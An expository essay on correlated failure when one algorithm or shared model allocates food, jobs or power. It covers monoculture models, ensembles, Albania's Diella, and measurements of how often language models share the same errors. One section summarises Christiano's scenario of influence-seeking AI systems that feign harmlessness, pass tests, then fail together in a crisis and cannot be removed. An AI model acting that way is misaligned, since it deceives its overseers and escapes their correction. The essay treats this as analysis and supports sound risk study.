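# Correlated failure in centralised algorithmic resource allocation

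## Centralised allocation and why AI may extend it

Resource allocation means dividing something limited, such as food, credit, electricity, hospital beds or computing time, among people, places or uses. The allocator is whoever or whatever decides the division. A correlated failure happens when many allocation decisions go wrong together, more often than they would if each went wrong independently. Artificial intelligence is relevant because a computer system can apply one decision rule to millions of cases, repeating any mistake in the rule across all of them. No AI system allocates the resources of a whole economy today, so the evidence comes from narrower systems, experiments, and economies that human planners ran.

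Suppose 200 shops in a region sell flour, milk and bread, and each manager decides what to order. Some order too much and some too little, and a customer who finds an empty shelf walks to the next shop. Under centralised allocation, one allocator decides for the whole population, so head office, or a program at head office, writes the orders for all 200 shops. Under shared-model allocation, the shops have separate owners who are free to order what they like, but all of them buy the same forecasting software and follow it, so the result can be much the same. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled the extreme case, in which one algorithm makes all the decisions of one kind, and call it a monoculture. In a polyculture, several different algorithms make those decisions.

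Now suppose the software's developers fitted it to ordinary weeks. A bridge closes, families stock up, and the forecast comes out a fifth too low, causing 200 shortages on one morning. If each shop runs short one day in a hundred, independently of the others, two given shops run short on the same day once in 10,000 days. If every shortage comes from the shared forecast, they run short together once in a hundred days. Each shop runs short no more often than before, but a customer who finds one short can no longer rely on the other.

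The harm an allocation mistake causes depends partly on tight coupling, a concept central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. The parts of a tightly coupled system affect one another quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. A region with three weeks of flour in its warehouses has time to find the mistake, but a region with two days of flour probably does not.

### From one wrong rule to a regional failure

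The argument that AI allocation could fail on a large scale is a chain of five conditions, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Decisions concentrate. One allocator, or one model behind many allocators, comes to decide for most of the shops.
2. The decisions share their errors. A centre could in principle run several different forecasts and compare them, so this does not follow automatically from concentration.
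3. Feedback weakens. Feedback is information about the results of allocations that reaches the allocator and can change its decisions. If head office counts only sales, an empty shelf looks like a lack of demand: nobody bought flour, because there was none. Sales are then a proxy, a measurable quantity that an algorithm uses in place of the thing that matters, which is whether people can eat.
4. Fallbacks disappear. A fallback is another way of getting the resource allocated when the main allocator fails, for instance a manager who still has the miller's telephone number and the authority to use it.
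5. The failure spreads in a cascade, a sequence in which each failure overloads or disables the next part. Shoppers from the empty towns drive to the neighbouring region and empty its shops too.

The worst outcome requires all five conditions, although shared errors and poor feedback are enough to cause a bad month. Good feedback shortens a failure, fallbacks make it less severe, and slack keeps it local. Centralisation also lets a correction reach all 200 shops as fast as the error did, but how much this helps depends almost entirely on whether anyone at the centre finds out that a correction is needed.

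### Hayek, Lange and the planner's knowledge

Economists were debating whether to centralise decisions long before computers could make many of them. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, defined planning as the interrelated decisions about allocating available resources. By that definition everybody plans, and the dispute is over whether one authority plans for the whole system or many people plan separately. His answer depended on who holds the relevant knowledge. A board of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but it could not hold what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as that a machine is idle, that a ship is sailing half empty, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when supplies fail.

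This knowledge is hard to send to a centre because statisticians produce totals by lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. A total for flour in the region, for example, does not show that one warehouse's flour is damp. Hayek therefore wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot". That person knows too little about everywhere else, but prices make up for this. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world economise without knowing why. Hayek also described the flow of goods as depending on "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", which is a fallback in the sense above that nobody had to design.

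His target was a proposal that the Polish economist Oskar Lange had made nine years earlier in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). Lange was answering an earlier objection from Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who held that a socialist planner would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations and in practice could not. He wanted the government to own the major industries and a central planning board to set prices (Econlib, *Oskar Ryszard Lange*). Instead of solving the equations, the board would start from arbitrary prices, raise a price when demand exceeded supply, lower it when supply exceeded demand, and repeat until the two matched. About thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought even this procedure old-fashioned, because a computer could solve the equations in under a second.

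He admitted that the 1936 essay had assumed, without showing, that the trial and error would converge. He also accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, in which case planners would have to fall back on the market. Long-term investment changes the incomes, techniques and wants on which current prices are based, so he left decisions about it to policy and mathematical programming.

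Lange's reply deals with the computing problem better than with the knowledge problem. Trial and error does draw on local knowledge, since buyers respond to the posted price using what they know. But the scheme depends on feedback, and the board sees only a shortage or a surplus, after it has occurred. Until the board adjusts the price, every mill and baker works from the same wrong one.

In the preprint *Crisis without Collapse*, the independent researcher Ova (2026) argues that any central replacement for prices fails because it can't do the computation or can't get truthful input, but concedes much of the computing half. For a planning problem with ten billion variables, the best known theoretical bound for linear programs implies about six days of work on a machine performing 10^18 operations a second. (The classical bound would give roughly three billion years.) Fixed costs and indivisible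 goods make the real problem harder than a linear program. Better hardware doesn't solve the input problem. If shops can report their needs for free and flour is allocated according to their reports, every shop has a reason to exaggerate. An AI planner would also learn from records of what people chose when they had to pay, and if prices were abolished, no new records of this kind would be produced. Ova offers this last point as an argument, not a theorem, and it applies only to a planner that replaces prices altogether, not to a supermarket chain that orders centrally but still charges its customers.

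### How AI moves the best place for decisions

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) take up the less extreme case in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They ask who should own and control assets inside an organisation, and how powerful AI would change the answer. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with an asset such as a shop. The parties first agree on who owns the shops. Then each invests effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party what it adds by joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. Because a manager's share depends partly on what she could earn alone, owning the shop gives her a stronger reason to invest in it.

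Against this stands the gain from coordination. Write V for what a little more of the manager's effort yields when she works with headquarters and her shop alone. If headquarters directs both shops together, the yield rises to λV, where λ is at least 1. If the manager works alone in a shop she owns, it falls to αV, where α lies between 0 and 1. In the managers' incentives, the terms that differ are λV/6 under central ownership and V/6 + αV/2 under local ownership. The central term is larger when

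λ > 1 + 3α.

When α is 0.2, centralisation is better if coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as productive. It can also be better below that threshold, because central ownership always strengthens headquarters' own incentive to invest.

Hayek's objection can be modelled by adding a second kind of asset, local knowledge. Each manager has knowledge that she cannot transfer, and her shop is worthless without it. Even if headquarters owns both shops, when it works with one manager the other shop contributes nothing, because the knowledge to run it is missing. The multiplier λ therefore no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership only removes the manager's reward for being able to manage alone, so local ownership gives the higher surplus.

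AI changes that by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to digitised records, systems that extract know-how from vehicle data and expert workers' transcripts, and patterns that no person could have found by hand. Once local knowledge can be transferred with the shop, the original condition, λ > 1 + 3α, applies again.

There remains the question of how much a headquarters can take in. Let there be N managers, alike in productivity, and let headquarters process only K of their assets, with the coordination gain arising only for those K. The sufficient condition becomes

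λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 200 shops and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can process only 20 shops needs a λ above 12, which is unrealistic, while one that can process all 200 needs a λ only just above 1.2. On this account, AI raises the processing capacity K because models accept longer inputs, run faster and look up facts in large external databases.

The logic is sound within the model's assumptions, but the model has no term for error. Every asset that headquarters processes receives the gain λ, so the model leaves out the possibility of a bad week in which all 200 forecasts are a fifth too low. Central ownership also removes the term αV/2, which matters in the model because it strengthens the manager's bargaining position, but would matter in a real shortage because she could keep running the shop. A firm could therefore follow the model correctly, centralise, earn more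 in every ordinary year, and give up its fallbacks without ever having estimated what they were worth.

### The evidence so far, and Goldfarb's reply

The examples that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite mostly predate modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built an expert system, a program of hand-written rules, that gave each store instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. One of its founders said the manager's job was now to execute the plan. Walmart connected every store to its headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 its Retail Link system was generating replenishment orders for each store.

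Markets have become more concentrated. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the sector's sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% now. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger, mainly in sales rather than headcount.

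These numbers are consistent with the theory but are a weak test of it. A large firm can let its branches make their own decisions, so a high market share is at best indirect evidence of centralisation. The technology involved was also mostly databases and networks, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of stronger AI. The Mrs. Fields and Walmart cases are better evidence because they show which decisions moved from shops to headquarters.

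They also list conditions that would keep decisions local. People on the spot still pick up some signals that nobody has turned into data, such as a facial expression or a tone of voice. Machine learning handles common cases well but rare ones badly, so a person may still do better on the rare ones. Communicating over a distance takes time, so a trading program or a drone cannot always wait for instructions. Machines cannot foresee every contingency, which is a reason to let a local agent act when something unexpected happens. Competition law, data-protection rules and professional licensing can all block centralisation that would otherwise be worthwhile, and people may want a human judge or pilot. The authors expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, but add that local decisions may be better in turbulent times, when quick reactions to local information are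 most valuable. This makes correlated failure harder to avoid, because centralising works well in ordinary weeks but removes the local manager who would be most useful in a disruption such as a bridge closure.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could instead decentralise decisions. He observes that much tacit knowledge is already at headquarters. A franchise's head office has expertise in marketing and supply chains, while the local branch works from a manual. If AI makes that central knowledge transferable, the owner of one restaurant can do the demand forecasting and stock control that used to require a large company, and may not need the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, and notes that millions of small sellers use Amazon's marketplace and Shopify for logistics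 and payments while making their own business decisions. Generative AI has also spread quickly; 40% of American adults under 65 were using it by late 2024. Goldfarb writes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model gives no specific reason why access to more powerful AI should stay narrow, and he doubts that conclusions about Hayek and socialism follow from a model of the firm.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can also flow in the reverse direction, but they argue that coordination will still favour the centre where shops depend heavily on one another. Neither side has strong enough data on AI to settle the question.

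The answer matters less for correlated failure, though, because separate owners can still rely on the same models. If Goldfarb is right and ten thousand restaurant owners do their own forecasting, but with the same two or three models, the result is shared-model allocation. He plausibly expects competition among several models to limit the power of the companies that develop them, but only measurement can show whether those models also make different mistakes.

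### Christiano's "correlated automation failure"

The AI-risk version of the idea has a different origin. In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a point at which people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". The systems he had in mind do more than share a mistake.

Christiano's argument starts from how developers train machine-learning systems. Training tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Some policies might aim at gaining influence, and these would score well too, because systems that perform well are trusted with more. Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. If it did, the systems would have every reason to be useful and look harmless, but only while people could still recover from a failure. He expects the breakdown to come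 in a period of weakness such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong after a local shock. As the disturbance grew, more systems would face conditions unlike those of their training and fail too, and frightened people would make matters worse.

In the flour example, a false assumption in the forecast causes an unintended shortage. A tester who thinks of closed bridges can discover the error in advance, and once engineers have fixed it, it stays fixed. An influence-seeking system would pass the same test because passing is useful to it. Many such systems would fail together, even without a shared blind spot, because the same moment would be advantageous to all of them. Christiano writes that his scenario differs from an ordinary accident because the influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards and people probably cannot get rid of them.

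The two ideas overlap. The first half of Christiano's post concerns proxies that stop tracking what people care about, such as when reported crime falls but actual crime does not, and he sees no clean line between a proxy that breaks down and a system that was never pursuing that proxy. The middle of his cascade, where one shock pushes system after system into unfamiliar conditions, could happen with software that has no hidden aims. Evidence about shared errors therefore bears on that part of the scenario, but it is not evidence of hidden aims. In the discussion under the post, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

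### What allocation systems decide in 2026

Walmart's ordering comes closest to the food-supply example. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that software writes each store's replenishment orders, while human category managers at the centre choose which items a store carries and in what quantities. Stores no longer make these decisions, but people at the centre still make a good part of them. This description relies on publications from 2006 and does not establish how many orders a person still reviews. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention Project Vend, a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model make every key decision for a small online shop. The model had far more discretion than Walmart's software, but over a much smaller business, and the shop did not make a profit.

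Albania has made the largest public claim. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual minister built on AI, and promised to transfer public procurement decisions from the ministries to Diella "step by step", according to 444's *Mesterséges intelligenciával generált miniszter került az albán kormányba* (2025). Procurement decides which companies receive public money, so this would have been full centralised allocation. By February 2026 the claim looked smaller. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quoted Rama as saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. In March he set 2027 as the date for completing the reform, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026).

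About a year after the appointment, Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The plans are fairly modest. In the new centralised procurement model, AI will analyse risk, prepare documentation and keep a virtual file on each business, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama has also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand. If that happens, it would preserve a channel for feedback.

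Prosecutors have charged the director of the state agency that built and runs Diella in a case about rigged tenders. El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used Diella's platform for the alleged fraud. The case still shows a common cause of failure outside the algorithm, since whoever manages a central allocator can affect every decision it makes. The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions.

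## How shared errors change the size of a failure

In the flour example, a shared forecast made shortages coincide without making them more frequent at any one shop. Now suppose a country has 100 districts, each with a 5% chance each season of running short of food because its allocator made a mistake. On average, five districts run short per season, whether the country has 100 separate allocators or only one. This is because the average is the sum of the 100 individual risks, which does not depend on whether the failures coincide.

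The spread around the average does depend on it. Let p be the probability that a district fails, n the number of districts, and r the correlation between the failures of any two districts, which is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. One district's outcome has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of n of these variances, plus a covariance of r·p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of districts. Dividing by n² turns the number of failures into a share, and the variance of the failed share comes to

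p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/n + r].

With p at 0.05 and n at 100, the average stays put while the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, grows tenfold:

| Correlation r | Average number of failed districts | Standard deviation, in districts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.8 |

With independent allocators, about 98% of seasons have between one and ten failed districts. With one allocator for the whole country, 95% of seasons have no failed districts and 5% have a hundred. The single allocator therefore has fewer failures in most seasons, and it has about a 60% chance of going ten seasons in a row without any.

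Adding districts does little to reduce variation in the failed share when failures are correlated, because it shrinks the term (1 − r)/n but leaves r unchanged. Going from 100 districts to 1,000 cuts the standard deviation of the failed share from 2.2% to 0.7% if failures are independent, but only from 9.9% to 9.8% if r is 0.2. At that correlation, the failed share among 100 districts varies about as much as it would among five independent ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulates language-model agents in a financial market and finds the same limit, with the risk from correlated errors persisting as the number of agents grows.

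### When neighbours can no longer help

If every failed district suffers the same harm, a government that cares only about average harm has no reason to prefer separate allocators. In a real shortage, though, a district is likely to suffer more when others fail too, because its neighbours can send it flour only if they have not run short themselves.

Suppose each failed district adds a loss of 1 if 20 or fewer fail, and a loss of 10 if more than 20 fail. With independent allocators, more than 20 districts fail about once in 50 million seasons, so the expected loss stays at 5. With one shared allocator, all 100 fail in 5% of seasons, for a loss of 1,000 each time, so the expected loss is 50. The shared allocator matches the independent ones only if its failure probability q satisfies 1,000q = 5, so q must be 0.5%, a tenth of the failure rate of the allocators it replaces.

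For correlations in between, the expected loss also depends on what produces the correlation. If a common cause makes every district fail in about 1% of seasons, and each district fails independently 4% of the time otherwise, then r = 0.2 and the expected loss is about 14. If instead the failure probability varies from season to season, following a beta distribution with the same average and the same r, the expected loss is about 28, because more seasons cross the threshold.

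The figures of 20 and 10 are invented, and real costs would probably rise more gradually. The example also assumes that districts are equal in size, that a district either fails or doesn't, that neighbours help while they can, and that a fault in the shared allocator reaches every district before anyone corrects it. A different cost curve could reverse the comparison. For example, if one emergency operation could supply any number of districts for the same money, having all the failures in one season would be cheaper.

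It is also hard to check whether a shared allocator meets the 0.5% standard. Reaching 95% confidence from its record alone would take about 600 seasons without a failure. A hundred independent allocators provide that many observations in six seasons.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse choices

In the district example, correlation does not change the average because one district's decision takes nothing away from another district. When decision-makers choose from the same pool, a shared algorithm can also lower the average. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can happen in hiring even without a shock or breakdown.

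In their model two firms, in random order, each hire the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. A small case shows the mechanism. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. For a firm's own evaluator, each such pair halves the probability. For the algorithm, which is slightly better, each pair multiplies it by 0.46. The evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The average value of the person a firm hires is:

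| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm makes a better hire by using the algorithm, whether or not its rival uses it. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 1.236, slightly less than the 1.241 it had before the algorithm existed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

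The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If both firms use the same algorithm and the first has hired the top name on its list, the second must take the next name. A firm with its own list can take the top name on that list, unless that person has already been hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. The first is that when two independent lists have different top names, the top name on one is on average better than the second name on the other. The second is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm chose with a less accurate ranking. Where both conditions hold, they prove that for any accuracy of the firms' own evaluators, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though together they would do better using their own evaluators.

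The effect is usually small. It is about 0.5% in the case above and about 4% in one that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated with normally distributed errors. In their example with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing a ranking makes no difference in the Plackett–Luce model, another standard way of generating imperfect rankings. The effect reverses with 15 candidates and errors that are extreme more often than normally distributed ones. A firm then does better using its rival's ranking than an independent one of equal accuracy.

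For allocation, the incentive to adopt the same model matters more than the size of the loss. If a forecasting model is a little better than what each of 100 districts has, each will choose it for its own good reasons, without being ordered to, and none will account for the added risk that they all fail together.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the comparison to many firms and to applicants with their own preferences. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus some error and makes offers to everyone above a cut-off score. Under monoculture, all firms use the same score for an applicant. Under polyculture, she has a separate score at each firm and gets a job if her highest score is above the cut-off. When there are many firms, the highest score ranks people very reliably. Suppose Alice is better than Bob, but any single score has a 25% chance of putting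 Bob ahead. The chance that Bob's highest score beats Alice's shrinks towards zero as the number of scores grows. In the limit, firms under polyculture hire only the best applicants, even though they never exchange information. Adding firms under monoculture does not change the errors, because every firm uses the same score.

This depends on extreme errors being rare. If they are common, an applicant's best score mostly reflects one lucky error, and hiring under polyculture becomes random. Monoculture also has a benefit for applicants, because anyone who gets one offer gets offers from every firm, so everyone who is hired gets her first choice.

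### The case against the critics

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden have since examined the objections to monoculture, and they find most of them weak. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) begins with the most prominent objection, raised by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, that if all employers use one algorithm, a person rejected by one employer is rejected by all.

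They answer that the number of jobs doesn't change. If firms hire in turn from one shared list, the first firm's second choice is the second firm's first choice. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work under either monoculture or polyculture. Peng and Garg had found the same in their model, where firms that share scores lower the cut-off until they fill their places. Under polyculture, a candidate can come second on all 90 lists and still not get a job, if a different person tops each list. The objection sounds stronger than it is because people tend to imagine a fixed pass mark. In that case, 90 separate assessments do give a person more chances than one, but more people also get jobs in total, so the comparison is no longer between two ways of filling the same jobs.

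Monoculture may still change who loses out. In Peng and Garg's model, it more often leaves out strong candidates whom firms would have hired with perfect information. Hedden and Raghavan say that whether it is harder on a particular social group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms' biases, and the assumptions can favour either system.

They also point out that the polyculture in these models is idealised, because real decision-makers share mistakes. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and companies train their algorithms on overlapping data and feed them the same CVs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a learning theory paper, studies how likely it is that k models all misjudge the same case. If each model learns from its own independent data and has probability q of error on that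 case, all k are wrong with probability q^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. If they learn from one dataset and some rare group is missing from it, all k can fail on that group, however many there are. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random dataset of 1,000 records contains no members 37% of the time. With 5,000 records, that falls to 0.7%. Retraining the models with different random settings would not help, because the dataset contains no evidence about the group.

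### Ensembles

Hedden and Raghavan argue that even if a polyculture's errors are independent, a monoculture can gain the same advantage by using an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the estimates of many. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Each estimate had a random error with standard deviation 0.5. In ordinary monoculture all firms used one estimate per candidate, in polyculture each firm had its own, and in ensemble monoculture all firms used the average of the polyculture's estimates. Over 1,000 runs for each number of firms, firms hired the best candidates under ensemble monoculture, slightly worse ones under polyculture, and somewhat worse ones still under ordinary monoculture. Ensemble monoculture did better than polyculture because every hiring decision used all the estimates instead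 of a single firm's.

Averaging several estimates reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If k estimates have error correlation r, the variance of the average error is the variance of a single error multiplied by [(1 − r)/k + r]. For 25 estimates whose errors each have a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 if the errors are independent. If r is 0.2, averaging reduces it only to 0.24.

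An ensemble can do very well in the district example. Suppose one central allocator takes a majority vote among five models, each of which is wrong in 5% of seasons. The second column below includes the common cause described earlier, which occurs in about 1% of seasons and now makes every model wrong at once.

| Arrangement | Expected loss, independent errors | Expected loss, with the common cause |
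|---|---|---|
| 100 separate allocators | 5 | 14 |
| One allocator, one model | 50 | 50 |
| One allocator, majority vote of five models | 1.2 | 11 |

The vote beats the separate allocators in both columns, so centralisation itself does not cause the damage. In the second column, though, the common cause accounts for about 10 of the loss in both the first and last rows, and voting can't remove that part. The central system is also a single point of failure. A corrupted data feed or a software fault that stops it once in 250 seasons would be enough to cancel its advantage in both columns.

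Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether ensembles are practical. Someone has to build and maintain all the component models, and if the components are individual managers' opinions, collecting them may defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

### A limit on the welfare loss

Their other reassurance is that firms will leave a bad monoculture if they can gain by doing so. They rely on a theorem from *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is a different Kleinberg). In its model, any number of firms choose among any number of shared and private rankings. When every firm chooses in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best possible total.

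The proof compares the people firms hire in the best arrangement with those they hire in an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by switching rankings. In the equilibrium, some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement have already gone to earlier firms. If these people account for at least half the total value of the best arrangement, the equilibrium also reaches half, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available to firms that switch to the ranking they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

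Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". Their result assumes that candidates' values are non-negative and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The bound on the loss loosens as rankings become more biased, rising from 2 to 5 if the correct order is only guaranteed to be half as likely as the wrong one. With arbitrary rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The condition on values also matters. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that with negative values, the total under monoculture can be negative even when the best total is positive.

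### Learning what works

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection is that learning may stop under a monoculture, a point critics have hardly developed. They model it with two options of unknown quality. People arrive one at a time and pick whichever option has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people abandon it and its record never recovers. Under monoculture everyone sees one common record, while under polyculture each of k groups sees only its own results and some shared initial data.

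A group that settles on the worse option stays there. If each group does this with probability w, given the initial data, then all k groups do so with probability w^k. With w = 20% and five groups, that is about 0.03%. As long as at least one group settles on each option, an observer with access to all the records will eventually see which is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period a monoculture is more likely to misidentify the better option.

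Hedden and Raghavan then simulated 200 rounds of hiring with 100 candidates, in which no two firms could hire the same person in the same round. Polyculture still led to better hires than ordinary monoculture, and it let an outside observer identify the best candidates more accurately afterwards. An ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information led to better hires than either, and left the observer about as well informed as polyculture did. They add that real platforms experiment deliberately, and that a few users with unusual tastes or a liking for risk can generate enough information for everyone.

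### From hiring to food and power

Hedden and Raghavan limit their conclusions to settings that resemble hiring and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. They also say that a quick comparison with crop failure should not convince anyone that algorithmic monoculture is bad. Their caution is fair, but it does not show that the comparison fails when the resource being allocated is food.

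The fixed-places argument mostly does not apply to food or electricity. In the hiring models, errors give jobs to the wrong people but do not change the number of jobs. An allocator of food also decides how much to grow, mill, store and move, and can get the total wrong. If the forecast for all 200 shops in the earlier flour example is a fifth too low, no other shop has the missing flour, because nobody ordered it. Separate forecasts would be too high for some shops and too low for others, and surplus flour could be moved to the shops that were short. In a power grid, supply has to match demand at every moment. If a shared forecast leaves too few generators running and operators do not disconnect some customers in time, many more customers can lose power than the shortfall would require.

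The argument works for a stock that allocation decisions cannot change in the short run, such as donated kidneys or next week's computing capacity in a data centre. It is less clear whether it works for lending. Hedden and Raghavan treat the amount that creditors want to lend as roughly fixed, but it can shrink if every lender's model raises its estimate of risk at the same time.

The limit on the welfare loss is even less useful here. It guarantees at least half the best possible result, which may be reassuring about the quality of new employees, but a country that gets half the food it could have had may starve. The proof also adds up the value of each hire separately, whereas the threshold in the district example makes each district's loss depend on how many others have failed. Firms in the hiring model are also free to switch algorithms. Districts that share an algorithm by choice may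 have this freedom, but districts under one central allocator do not.

The argument about learning, by contrast, is stronger for food than for hiring. Two firms cannot employ the same person, so some must try lower-ranked candidates even when they share a ranking. But every district can sow the same seed, as most American maize growers in effect did before the corn blight of 1970. If all districts follow one recommendation, nobody learns how the alternatives would have done, and the theorem about two options applies almost directly.

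The points about correlated polycultures and ensembles also apply here, and both depend on r. A hundred districts with separate AI systems are safer than a hundred districts sharing one system only to the extent that the separate systems make different mistakes. The benefit of an ensemble likewise depends on its components making different mistakes. Researchers have begun to measure how much the mistakes of current AI models differ.

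## How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Two suppliers' forecasts can be wrong on the same morning, and they can also be wrong in the same direction, in which case one supplier's surplus can't cover the other's shortage. Researchers who measure shared errors usually capture one of these kinds of overlap better than the other. Their results also depend heavily on the baseline they choose for how much overlap to expect if the systems had nothing in common.

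### Wrong answers to exam questions

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used recorded answers from two public leaderboards that test many language models on the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford's leaderboard, HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the one from the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. They left out the questions that both got right so that two models would not look alike merely because both are good.

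When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on HELM, where each question has three wrong options, and 13% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have nine. Agreement was above this baseline for 97.5% of pairs on HELM and all pairs on Hugging Face.

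Some of this agreement obviously comes from models being related. When two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who contracted with both companies to spread the risk would have gained almost no protection and had no easy way to discover this.

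Other things equal, two models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more on HELM. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more on HELM. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with accuracy, using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. In a preliminary analysis, they found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes this trend stronger.

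The trend also affects the use of one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Random choice is too low a baseline for some purposes, though. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, such as the number anyone would get in a sum by dropping a minus sign. Better models may also rule out the implausible options and choose the same plausible wrong one, which would raise their agreement even if they had little else in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question, and uses that as the baseline for a given pair. *When LLMs Agree, Are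 They Right?* (2026) notes that models also favour certain positions in the list of options, and allows for this by shuffling each model's own wrong answers among the questions. In its small test on 46 hard science questions, one comparison between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model rested on only 12 questions that both got wrong, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

The right baseline depends on the question. Testing whether two models resemble each other more than any two competent test-takers would requires correcting for wrong answers that look plausible. A government estimating how many districts will fail together should not make this correction, because a mistake that every model is prone to is a common cause like any other. Human officials may be prone to the same mistake, in which case the AI systems have not made things worse.

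### Newer models

The leaderboard models are now old, and the newest models in Kim and colleagues' hiring test, described below, date from 2024. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests frontier models, the most capable on the market, as judges that pick the better of two answers. On RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, the errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42. Among Google's Gemini models alone the figure was 0.40, so using judges from different providers did not reduce the correlation. This correlation measures whether judges are wrong on the same cases, so it is similar to r in the district example. By the variance formula, six frontier judges with an average correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

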